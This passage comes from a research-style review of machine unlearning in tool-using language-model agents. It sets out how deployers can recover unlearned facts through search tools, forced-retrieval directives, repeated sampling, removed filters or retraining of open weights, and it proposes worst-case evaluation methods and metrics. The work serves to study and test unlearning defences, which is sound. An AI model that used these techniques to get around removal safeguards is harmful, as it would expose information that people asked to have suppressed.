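In an agent, the program that calls the model receives a tool's output before the model does. A deployer can therefore have the program print the gillyweed passage on the screen and ignore whatever the model writes afterwards. Training the model can't prevent this. One of the harder cases for ATU is when the model is told to copy tool output exactly, but a line of ordinary code could do that more reliably.

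Many assistants already display their sources, for good reasons. A user of such an assistant might see a refusal next to a link or an extract that answers the question. The developer would then have disclosed the unlearned fact without trying to get around the unlearning.

A deployer who wants a written answer can give the passage to another model. Finding one word in a short passage is easy, so even a small model would often be good enough. If the weights are open, the deployer can also retrain the unlearned model. O'Brien and colleagues report that retraining consistently undoes existing protections within several hundred steps.

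ATU can impose no more effort on a determined deployer than the easiest alternative requires. For one question, the deployer can read a search result in a few seconds. For ten thousand questions, reading would be slow, but switching to another model may take only a small change to the program. Switching is harder if the deployer depends on something unusual about the unlearned model, such as specialist training that no other model has.

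### Whom the training still affects

| Deployer | What the training can still do |
|---|---|
| Adds search for ordinary reasons | Make the assistant repeat forgotten facts less often, without the developer having to do anything |
| Has to keep the fact from users | Catch some of what the developer's own safeguards miss |
| Wants the fact and has open weights | Very little |
| Wants the fact but must use a hosted model | Stop that model from finding or explaining the fact, but not hide the tools' output |

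The first row describes the developer in Chen and colleagues' copyright scenario. Their main experiment fits this developer well because nobody adjusted the agent to increase recovery. The fall in the forget score after Stage 2 is therefore best read as an estimate of how much ATU reduces accidental recovery, though the trained model sometimes gives a false answer instead of refusing.

Adaptive attacks are still relevant to accidental recovery, because developers adapt their agents too. A developer who wants an assistant to answer more questions about writers correctly will try different tools and instructions, then keep the ones that work best. If the test questions include some about the forgotten target, this process selects for recovery, even though the developer has never heard of the unlearning. With thousands of developers doing this, some would probably find configurations that leak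 much more than average.

The last row covers a deployer who reaches the model over the internet while the provider keeps the weights. A company might also require its staff to use one approved model. Such a deployer can't retrain the model, and the tools' output passes through the provider's servers before the model reads it, so the provider can inspect the text and block some of it. This is impossible in Chen and colleagues' threat model. But if the deployer runs the tools, their output reaches the deployer's program first.

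An employee who uses the finished assistant may have less control than the person who built it. If the program shows only the model's final answer, the employee can't see the tools' output or change the tools. ATU could make a real difference here, because within the assistant the employee can get the fact only through the model. Somebody with a web browser can still search for it outside the assistant.

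### Filters and access rules at the tools

Chen and colleagues suggest combining ATU with measures applied to the tools, such as filtering the retrieved text, restricting access to some sources, rewriting search requests, or monitoring a run and intervening before the final answer. They leave these measures to future work and did not test them.

Whoever runs such a measure must control the place where it operates. A developer can put a filter in the agent program, a search company can put one in its search engine, and the provider of a hosted model can check text as it arrives. The provider of downloadable weights can only publish a filter with the model, and a deployer who wanted the fact would leave the filter out.

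The same limit applies to two kinds of suppression in Ren and colleagues' survey. In one, the operator keeps the forget data in a searchable store, and a question that matches it triggers an instruction to keep the information confidential. In the other, the system compares possible answer words with the stored data and blocks any matches. A deployer who controls the prompt can delete the instruction, and one who runs the model can turn off the blocking.

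Removing the record itself is more effective if its owner is willing. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that keeps much of its factual knowledge in an external memory, where an operator can delete entries to make it forget. On TOFU, a statistical test could not distinguish the result from a model trained only on the retain data (p > 0.05), and the model stayed useful, whereas NPO reduced usefulness. The test doesn't prove that the two models are equivalent, but the result shows how much easier unlearning is when the operator controls the memory. A deployer with a copy of the old memory could restore the deleted entries.

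When a tool's operator deletes a fact, the deletion affects every agent that uses the tool, whichever model the agent runs on. How much this helps depends on how many other sources have the fact. If one publisher's database holds the only searchable copy of a book, the publisher can refuse access and the deployer can't search the book anywhere else. But a deployer looking for Stephen King's birthplace can switch to another search engine. Access rules therefore work best for scarce or private information, and the facts about celebrities in RWKU are close to the worst case.

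A filter also needs a description of what to block. Bogen and colleagues point out that an operator may therefore have to keep the information it wants to suppress. To block Edda Marlow's birthplace, for example, a filter would need at least her name and perhaps "Tarnwick". A provider that sent this list to every deployer would tell them which facts somebody wanted removed. A list containing only her name would reveal less, but the filter would then also block harmless pages about her novels.

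Cooperative developers still need to be told about a removal. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, as Ren and colleagues describe it, a company that has made personal data public must take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data about an erasure request. A model provider could send similar notices to its customers, or make filtering a condition of its licence. This would help developers who want to comply and might deter some who don't, but developers could still ignore the terms.

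A filter and ATU could work well together for a developer who does want to keep a fact from users. Suppose the filter misses 10% of the pages that contain the fact, and the model repeats the fact from half of the pages it reads. If the failures are independent, the fact gets through from 5% of the pages. They probably aren't independent, because a town history that mentions Marlow's birthplace in passing, without her full name, could get past the filter and also look harmless to the model.

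## Measuring how much an unlearned agent withstands

The 5% that gets past both the filter and the model is an average over pages, and a deployer who chooses the pages can do better than average. For this reason, Lin and colleagues used the worst case when they defined agent unlearning for AUBench.

### Two limits and a budget

Let A be the agent before unlearning and A⁻ the agent after it. Their measure Rec is the highest average score E[S(τ)] that any permitted way of running the agent achieves, where S is the amount that a trajectory τ gives away. Unlearning succeeds if

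Rec(A⁻) ≤ ε_f and Util(A) − Util(A⁻) ≤ ε_r

where Util is the agent's average usefulness on retain questions. The limit ε_f caps recovery, and ε_r caps the loss of usefulness.

Lin and colleagues' experiments are much narrower than this definition. They score only the final answer and run each model in four set-ups with fixed prompts. Taking the worst of the four still changes the result. Qwen3-8B after KL unlearning scored 16.8 on forget questions by itself but 36.9 with memory and search, so its recovery is at least 36.9.

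An agent that picks its words partly at random will leak almost anything eventually, so a practical test needs a budget B, as in the deployer's search for tools and prompts. With all four moves included, the highest recovery becomes

R(t, r, h, d; B) = max E[S(τ)]

where t is the set of tools the deployer may use, r the number of wordings they may try for each question, h the number of tool calls they may chain, and d the kinds of source they may search, from an encyclopedia entry to a passing mention in a town history. The maximum runs over all attacks that stay within these limits and cost no more than B. The robustness boundary is then every combination of t, r, h, d and B for which R stays at or below ε_f.

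Giving the deployer more options cannot lower R, because they can ignore the extra ones. So if an agent fails against one set of options, it also fails against any larger set that includes them. In this invented example, ε_f is 20% and the budget is large enough for the deployer to try every option in each cell.

| Permitted attack | 1 wording | 5 wordings | 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 8% | 14% | 23% |
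| Web search and a book database | 12% | 22% | 35% |
| Both, with up to three chained calls | 13% | 26% | 41% |

The agent stays within the limit in four of the nine cells. Five wordings with the book database produce 22%, which is over the limit, so the experimenter knows that the three other cells with at least as many wordings and tools will fail too.

The choice of the limit ε_f can determine whether a model passes. In the forced-retrieval experiment by Chen and colleagues, the ATU model scored 47.5 with its usual instructions and 59.6 with the most effective directive. It would fail with a limit of 50 and pass with a limit of 60, so a report of such a test should give the scores as well as the verdict.

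### What a successful attack proves

Since R is a maximum, any attack within the budget gives a lower bound on it, and later failed attacks don't reduce that bound. The directive that scored 59.6 shows that the ATU model's recovery on those questions is at least 59.6, apart from sampling error.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. In K-Bench, Yu and colleagues asked the same questions in their usual wording and in one paraphrase. On Mistral-7B, the paraphrase lowered leakage by 0.6 to 2.3 points for every method they tried, which shows only that this one paraphrase did not help. On the other two models, the paraphrase also changed how often the agent finished its task. The untouched Llama agent's failure rate fell from 50.5% to 29.0%, while the untouched Qwen agent's rose from 32.5% to 67.0%. The leak rates for those models are therefore hard to compare between the two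 wordings.

An attack can also fail because unlearning has broken the agent. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer forget questions with "I don't know". Its leak score as an agent was only 6.8%, but 98% of its runs failed to finish properly. Outside the agent, given four possible answers, the same model rated the right one as most probable 95% of the time, compared with 11% for a model retrained without the secrets. The unlearned model still had the knowledge, and a deployer whose agent program tolerated more errors might well have recovered it.

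A failed search is more convincing if the same search succeeds against an agent that is known to leak. An experimenter could first run it on the original model, or on one that has gone through NPO alone. If it recovered 90% of the answers there and 10% from the ATU model, the low figure would at least not be due to a useless attack. Yu and colleagues apply a simple version of this check by giving no verdict on a method if the agent without unlearning leaks on fewer than 10% of questions, because there is then too little leakage to remove.

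### Six channels and four hiding places

Any of these tests also needs a rule for what counts as recovery. K-Bench, unlike Chen and colleagues' final-answer rule, counts leaks anywhere in the run, which Yu and colleagues divide into six channels:

- the model's written reasoning
- the arguments of its tool calls
- those arguments together with the tools' replies
- the passages returned by the search tool
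- the final answer
- a summary that the experimenters request with a new prompt afterwards

The leak rate is the share of questions for which the complete secret appears in at least one channel.

The secrets are the birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers of 5,000 invented people, of whom the agent should forget 1,000. In each experiment, Yu and colleagues put the secrets in exactly one of four places: the model's weights, its prompt, a searchable collection of text passages, or a database with a field for each fact. In each run, they asked 200 questions about the people the agent should forget, and most of the Llama results come from three runs. These are the leak rates without any unlearning.

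| Where the secret is | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 69.5% | 65.0% | 44.0% |
| Prompt | 22.3% | 99.2% | 5.0% |
| Text passages | 60.2% | 61.3% | 34.5% |
| Database | 85.5% | 37.3% | 82.8% |

The headline range of 22–86% comes from the last three rows for Llama. In those experiments, the tests from TOFU and MUSE found almost nothing, because they query the model without its prompt or tools and the secrets had never been in the weights. The results show that testing only the model isn't enough to show that a whole assistant is free of the secrets, but they aren't evidence that an unlearning method failed, since nobody had applied one.

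How often a run reveals the secret depends heavily on how much of it an observer can read. With the secret in Llama's weights, the final answer alone revealed it on 15.2% of questions, and adding the requested summary raised this to 68.2%. This version of the model differs slightly from the one in the table. The summary prompt runs outside the agent's loop, so it can draw out a fact even when the agent has failed to finish. With the secret in text passages, Llama's rate stayed at 20.3% when the observer could also read the summary and written reasoning, and rose to 60.2% once the observer could read the tool calls and replies.

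Yu and colleagues also classified how well each method worked, first from the answer alone and then from all six channels. A tally of their results shows that 14 of 57 verdicts changed. Results for StaR, a filter that removes protected information from the model's reasoning, show how this happens. On a set of realistically formatted birth dates in a database, StaR cut leaks in Llama's final answers from 99.4% to 1.4%, but the tool's replies still contained the date 99.4% of the time.

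Written reasoning can be just as revealing. Yu and colleagues tested six newer models through commercial interfaces that return reasoning along with the answer. When the secret was in the prompt, it appeared in the reasoning on 75% to 100% of questions.

### Found but not repeated

When a tool's reply contains the secret but the answer doesn't, the agent found the fact and did not pass it on. A single leak rate for all channels can't separate this from a run in which the model also told the user. For tool-mediated recovery, a more useful figure is the probability that the model repeats an answer, given that the answer was in an observation:

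P(repeated | found) = runs with the secret in the answer and in an observation / runs with the secret in an observation.

This is the last of the three terms that determine recovery from an indirect source, and the one ATU is meant to reduce. Yu and colleagues don't report it, but their published rates are enough to calculate it, because in these experiments every leak also appeared in the channel with the tools' replies.

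| Agent | Text: found | Text: in answer | Text: repeated if found | Database: found | Database: in answer | Database: repeated if found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2% | 20.3% | 34% | 85.5% | 83.2% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with StaR | 60.2% | 9.7% | 16% | 85.7% | 46.3% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 4.5% | 10% | 88.3% | 83.2% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 71.0% | 65.5% | 92% | 96.5% | 93.0% | 96% |

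None of these models had unlearned the secrets, so forgetting does not explain the low figures for text passages. Llama failed to finish 48% of its runs with text passages, while Qwen3.8-Flash failed to finish only 2% and repeated nearly everything it found. Either model may also have overlooked the fact in a longer passage. An unlearned model that repeated 34% of what it found in text could therefore be withholding facts or performing as poorly as ordinary Llama. Running the same test on the model before unlearning would show which.

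The result for Qwen3.8-Flash also suggests that tests on small models may understate what a better agent would reveal. All the ATU experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

A tester could report three rates for each agent: how often the tools returned the answer, how often the model wrote the answer anywhere, and how often the model included it in its final answer. The first rate depends partly on the model, which writes the search requests, but a deployer who controls the tools can read their replies whether or not the model repeats them. The other two rates measure how often the model itself disclosed the answer.

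### Twenty methods on one scale

Yu and colleagues tried twenty published methods, nearly all of which change the model's weights, on each of three models. To compare them, they combine forgetting, retained knowledge and the health of the agent in one number:

K = (1 − L_f) × (1 − |ΔL_r|) × (1 − ΔD)

L_f is the average leak score on forget questions, using the worst channel for each question and giving partial credit for partial leaks, such as revealing only the city from an address. ΔL_r is the change in the same score on retain questions, where the agent should reveal the facts. ΔD is the increase in the share of runs that fail to finish properly, or zero if that share falls. A perfect method would score 1.

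One method, which pushes the model's internal activations away from the forget material, shows why the last two factors are necessary. It reduced Llama's forget leaks to zero. It also lowered the retain score by 0.797 and raised the share of failed runs from 46% to 100%, so

K = 1 × (1 − 0.797) × (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.093.

The same model without any unlearning scores 0.231, because it doesn't leak every secret. The method is worse than doing nothing.

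Of the 60 combinations of method and model, 32 ended in what Yu and colleagues call terminal collapse, in which at least half of the runs failed on the forget or retain questions. Half of those 32 failed on every run. The label means less for Llama, because its agent already failed on 50.5% of questions before unlearning. Two of its sixteen collapsed versions were only slightly worse.

The best method differed from model to model. FLAT, a form of refusal tuning, did best on Llama (0.763), RMU on Mistral (0.726), and LoKU, which trains a small set of added weights, on Qwen (0.743). A provider who picked a method from results on one model could choose badly for another. FLAT, for example, caused terminal collapse on Mistral and Qwen.

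A score that multiplies several factors can hide a serious fault in one of them, so Yu and colleagues also ranked only the methods that kept at least 80% of the retained answers and raised the share of failed runs by no more than 20 points. One method passed on Llama, six on Mistral and ten on Qwen. Only ELM, which steers the model away from a concept, passed on all three, and its leak score on Llama was still about 65%.

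Models retrained without the secrets scored 0.669 on Llama, 0.871 on Mistral and 0.927 on Qwen, so even ideal unlearning falls short of 1 on this scale. The retrained models sometimes matched part of a secret by accident, and they behaved differently from the original on retain questions. On Llama, 63% of the retrained model's runs also failed. FLAT scored higher than the retrained Llama, at 0.763, but it can't have forgotten the secrets better than a model that never saw them.

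ECO, another method that is not among the twenty, came close to the retrained models or beat them, with 0.911 on Mistral and 0.920 on Qwen. It leaves the weights alone and scrambles the target's name before the model reads the question. Yu and colleagues specified which questions were about forget targets, but a real system would have to detect them and would make mistakes. A deployer who runs the model could also skip the scrambling.

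We can infer little about tool-mediated recovery from these rankings. Yu and colleagues tested the twenty methods on secrets that were only in the weights, so the tools could not return them. Their tests with secrets in the tools used models that had never learned those secrets. Researchers could extend K-Bench to the case Chen and colleagues study by putting the same secret in both the weights and the tools, unlearning it from the weights, and checking whether the agent still gives the answer.

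### Answers that each metric misjudges

ROUGE-L recall, the score that Chen and colleagues use for famous people, counts only the words an answer shares with the reference. "Stephen King was not born in Portland, Maine" would score 100 against the reference "Portland, Maine", the same as a correct answer. "Maine's largest city" reveals the birthplace to anyone who knows the state but would score 50 at most.

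Token F1, which Lin and colleagues use, penalises extra words but ignores word order, and it gives a lot of credit for ordinary phrases when reference answers are long. On the question about Raven Marais's childhood, for example, the Qwen model's answer about a different person, Simon Makoni, scored 16.9%. Another answer named the right author but moved the childhood to Bangkok, which the reference does not mention, and scored 22.9%. Qwen3-8B after KL unlearning averaged 16.8% on all 200 forget questions, so many of its answers could be as wrong as these. One example isn't enough to establish how high wrong answers usually score, but testing a model that never learned about the authors could establish this.

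A model judge can recognise denials and paraphrases, so it should avoid both mistakes. But it makes others. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the judge gave a high score to an answer that had the wrong professions for an author's parents. The scores also depend on which model is the judge, as the ATU experiments with three judges showed.

Short factual answers reduce these problems. If the reference answer is a date or a place, experimenters can list the accepted forms in advance, mark answers right or wrong, and use a judge only for denials and paraphrases. They should check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it scored as safe, because checking only the apparent leaks won't reveal the ones it missed.

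### The average and the best attack

The ATU model's forget score rises from 47.5 without a directive to an average of 50.6 across the five forced-retrieval directives, an increase of 3.1 points. With the most effective directive, it rises to 59.6, an increase of 12.1 points. The average is the expected score for a deployer who picks one of the five at random. An adaptive adversary can compare them and use the most effective one, so the maximum is the right summary for that case.

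Choosing the best directive for each question could only raise the figure further. How much depends on whether the directives succeed on the same questions. If the strongest directive succeeds on every question that any other does, the figure stays at 59.6. If each answer were wholly right or wrong and the directives succeeded independently, at least one would succeed on about 97% of questions. The true figure is probably well between the two, but the published averages aren't enough to narrow the range. Scores for individual questions could narrow it, and Chen and colleagues' logs should contain the data to calculate them.

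An average can also hide differences between targets. A mean score of 47.5 across 100 people could come from everyone scoring 47.5, or from some scoring over 90 and others near zero. A person who has asked for their data to be removed cares about their own score, so a test should also report the worst individual scores.

### Trying the same question again

A deployer can try again without a new directive by asking the same question with random sampling turned on. As with new phrasings, repeated attempts make a leak more likely. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of leaking it at least once.

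This calculation assumes that every question has the same 5% chance of leaking. An agent that always leaks on one question in twenty and never on the rest has the same average, but ten attempts would still recover only 5%. If half of the questions leak 10% of the time and the other half never do, ten attempts recover about 33%. For a given average, variation between questions always makes repeated attempts less effective, so ten independent attempts can recover at most 40%.

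To find the real figure, an experimenter has to run each question many times. Suppose a question leaks in c of n runs. The chance that a random selection of k of those runs contains at least one leak is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With one leak in 20 runs, ten of the runs chosen at random would include it half of the time. Averaging this value over all questions estimates the recovery from k attempts without assuming that the questions are alike.

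The existing benchmarks for unlearned agents do not measure the effect of asking the same question repeatedly. Yu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, so asking again should give nearly the same run. Chen and colleagues report one score per condition. The closest evidence comes from models without tools, where Qian and colleagues recovered many suppressed answers by sampling words at random. An agent could vary more from run to run, because a small change in a search request can bring back a different page.

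### When no attempt leaks

A test with no leaks does not show that the probability of a leak is zero. If the true probability per trial is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 trials produce no leak, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1% per trial. At that rate, a deployer who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a leak.

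In K-Bench, FLAT leaked no complete secret on Llama across 200 forget questions. With a sample of that size, the upper bound on the rate of complete leaks is about 1.5%. This bound applies only to questions and prompts like those Yu and colleagues used, so other attacks need to be tested separately.

The trials must also be independent. Thirty runs on each of ten questions make 300 runs, but if the answer to each question either always leaks or never does, there are only ten separate results. The upper bound on the share of leaking questions is then about 26%. Ten questions about one author may be even less informative, because recognising the author's name could determine how the model responds to all of them.

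### Four agents to compare

An attack's score is easier to interpret next to the scores of agents that differ in only one respect.

| Model | Tools | What its score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | On | How much the attack recovers |
| Original | On | How much it recovers when the model has forgotten nothing |
| Unlearned | Off | How much comes from the weights and the agent's instructions |
| Never trained on the target | On | How much the tools supply to a model with no memory of the target |

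All four should receive the same attack, including any directive or new tool. Otherwise the original model's score will be too low to serve as a ceiling, as it was for the forced-retrieval scores.

An unlearned model can score high because it reads the answers through its tools or because it still has the knowledge in its weights. Comparing it with a model that never saw the target separates these explanations. Suppose the comparison model recovers 70% of the answers with tools. An unlearned model that recovers 72% is then doing little more than reading, while one that recovers 85% probably still has some of the knowledge in its weights. An ATU model that recovers 30% is withholding answers that the comparison model would give from reading alone.

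Training such a model is impractical for a celebrity who appears all over the web. It is feasible for TOFU's invented authors, because an experimenter can teach one copy of a model about all 200 authors and another about only 190. Lin and colleagues describe such a reference agent as part of AUBench but report no results for it. Yu and colleagues trained reference models without the secrets, but tested them with tools that also lacked the secrets.

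For each agent, the experimenter should also save every observation and calculate how often the model repeats an answer it has found. The experimenter should separately count leaks where no observation contains the answer, because these suggest that the answer came from the weights.

### Tuning the attack on other questions

An experimenter who picks the best of many attacks and reports its score on the same questions used to pick it will tend to overestimate its success rate. Suppose ten attacks each have a true success rate of 50%, and the experimenter tries each on 20 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 67% because of random variation alone, so it would not be a valid lower bound on recovery.

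Evaluators should tune the attack on one set of questions and report its score on another. On RWKU, the adversary could choose tools and wording using the questions about 50 people, then use them unchanged on the questions about 50 others. This also mimics a deployer who practises on facts they already know. A deployer interested in one person might instead practise on known facts about that person, so a second test could divide each person's questions into a tuning set and a test set. If the attack chooses a new wording after each failed attempt, the rule for choosing it must stay fixed during the final test and must not use the reference answers.

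To compare two agents on the same questions, Yu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions where one agent leaks the answer and the other doesn't, since only these show which agent leaks more. If the first agent alone leaks 40 answers and the second alone leaks 20, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance a little over 1% of the time. Small differences should be treated with caution even with greedy decoding. When Yu and colleagues repeated 36 measurements with the same settings, the leak rate usually changed by about half a percentage point, but in one case it changed by 4 points.

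### Refusals, blanks and retained knowledge

A forget score should come with the number of refusals, false answers, empty answers and unfinished runs, for both forget and retain questions. AUBench shows why it helps to count these separately. With memory and search, Lin and colleagues' Qwen model after GD unlearning returned nothing on 13.0% of forget questions and 14.7% of retain questions, so its empty answers were a general fault. Refusals made up 9.5% of its answers to forget questions but only 0.3% on retain questions, so they were largely specific to the target knowledge.

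Evaluators should apply the same attack to retain questions as to forget questions. An instruction to retrieve before answering may improve the agent's answers about other writers, and a long chain of tools may make the agent fail on every question. The retain set should also include questions close to the target, such as where other horror writers were born.

### One move, then all four

Testing every combination of the deployer's four moves would take 16 conditions. A smaller plan uses ten: no moves, each move alone, each set of three, and all four together. The single-move tests show what each move can achieve alone, and the three-move tests show which moves the full attack depends on. With 200 questions and ten runs per question, this plan takes 20,000 runs for each model, not counting the runs needed to tune the attacks.

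A combination of moves can recover much more than each move does alone. For example, an agent could recover the birthplace by looking for a town history with a tool that searches local archives. Neither move would raise the forget score alone, because an agent whose only tool is a film database can't use a town history, and the archive tool doesn't help an agent that never looks for the town.

Each condition should have the same budget, and the report should show how recovery grows with the budget. If recovery is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure is probably well below the maximum. The search with all four moves has far more possibilities to cover, so it may find a weaker attack than a search that only changes the tools. That would be a fault in the search, since an adversary with all four moves can still choose to change only the tools. The experimenter should then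 use the higher of the two recovery scores as the lower bound for the full adversary.
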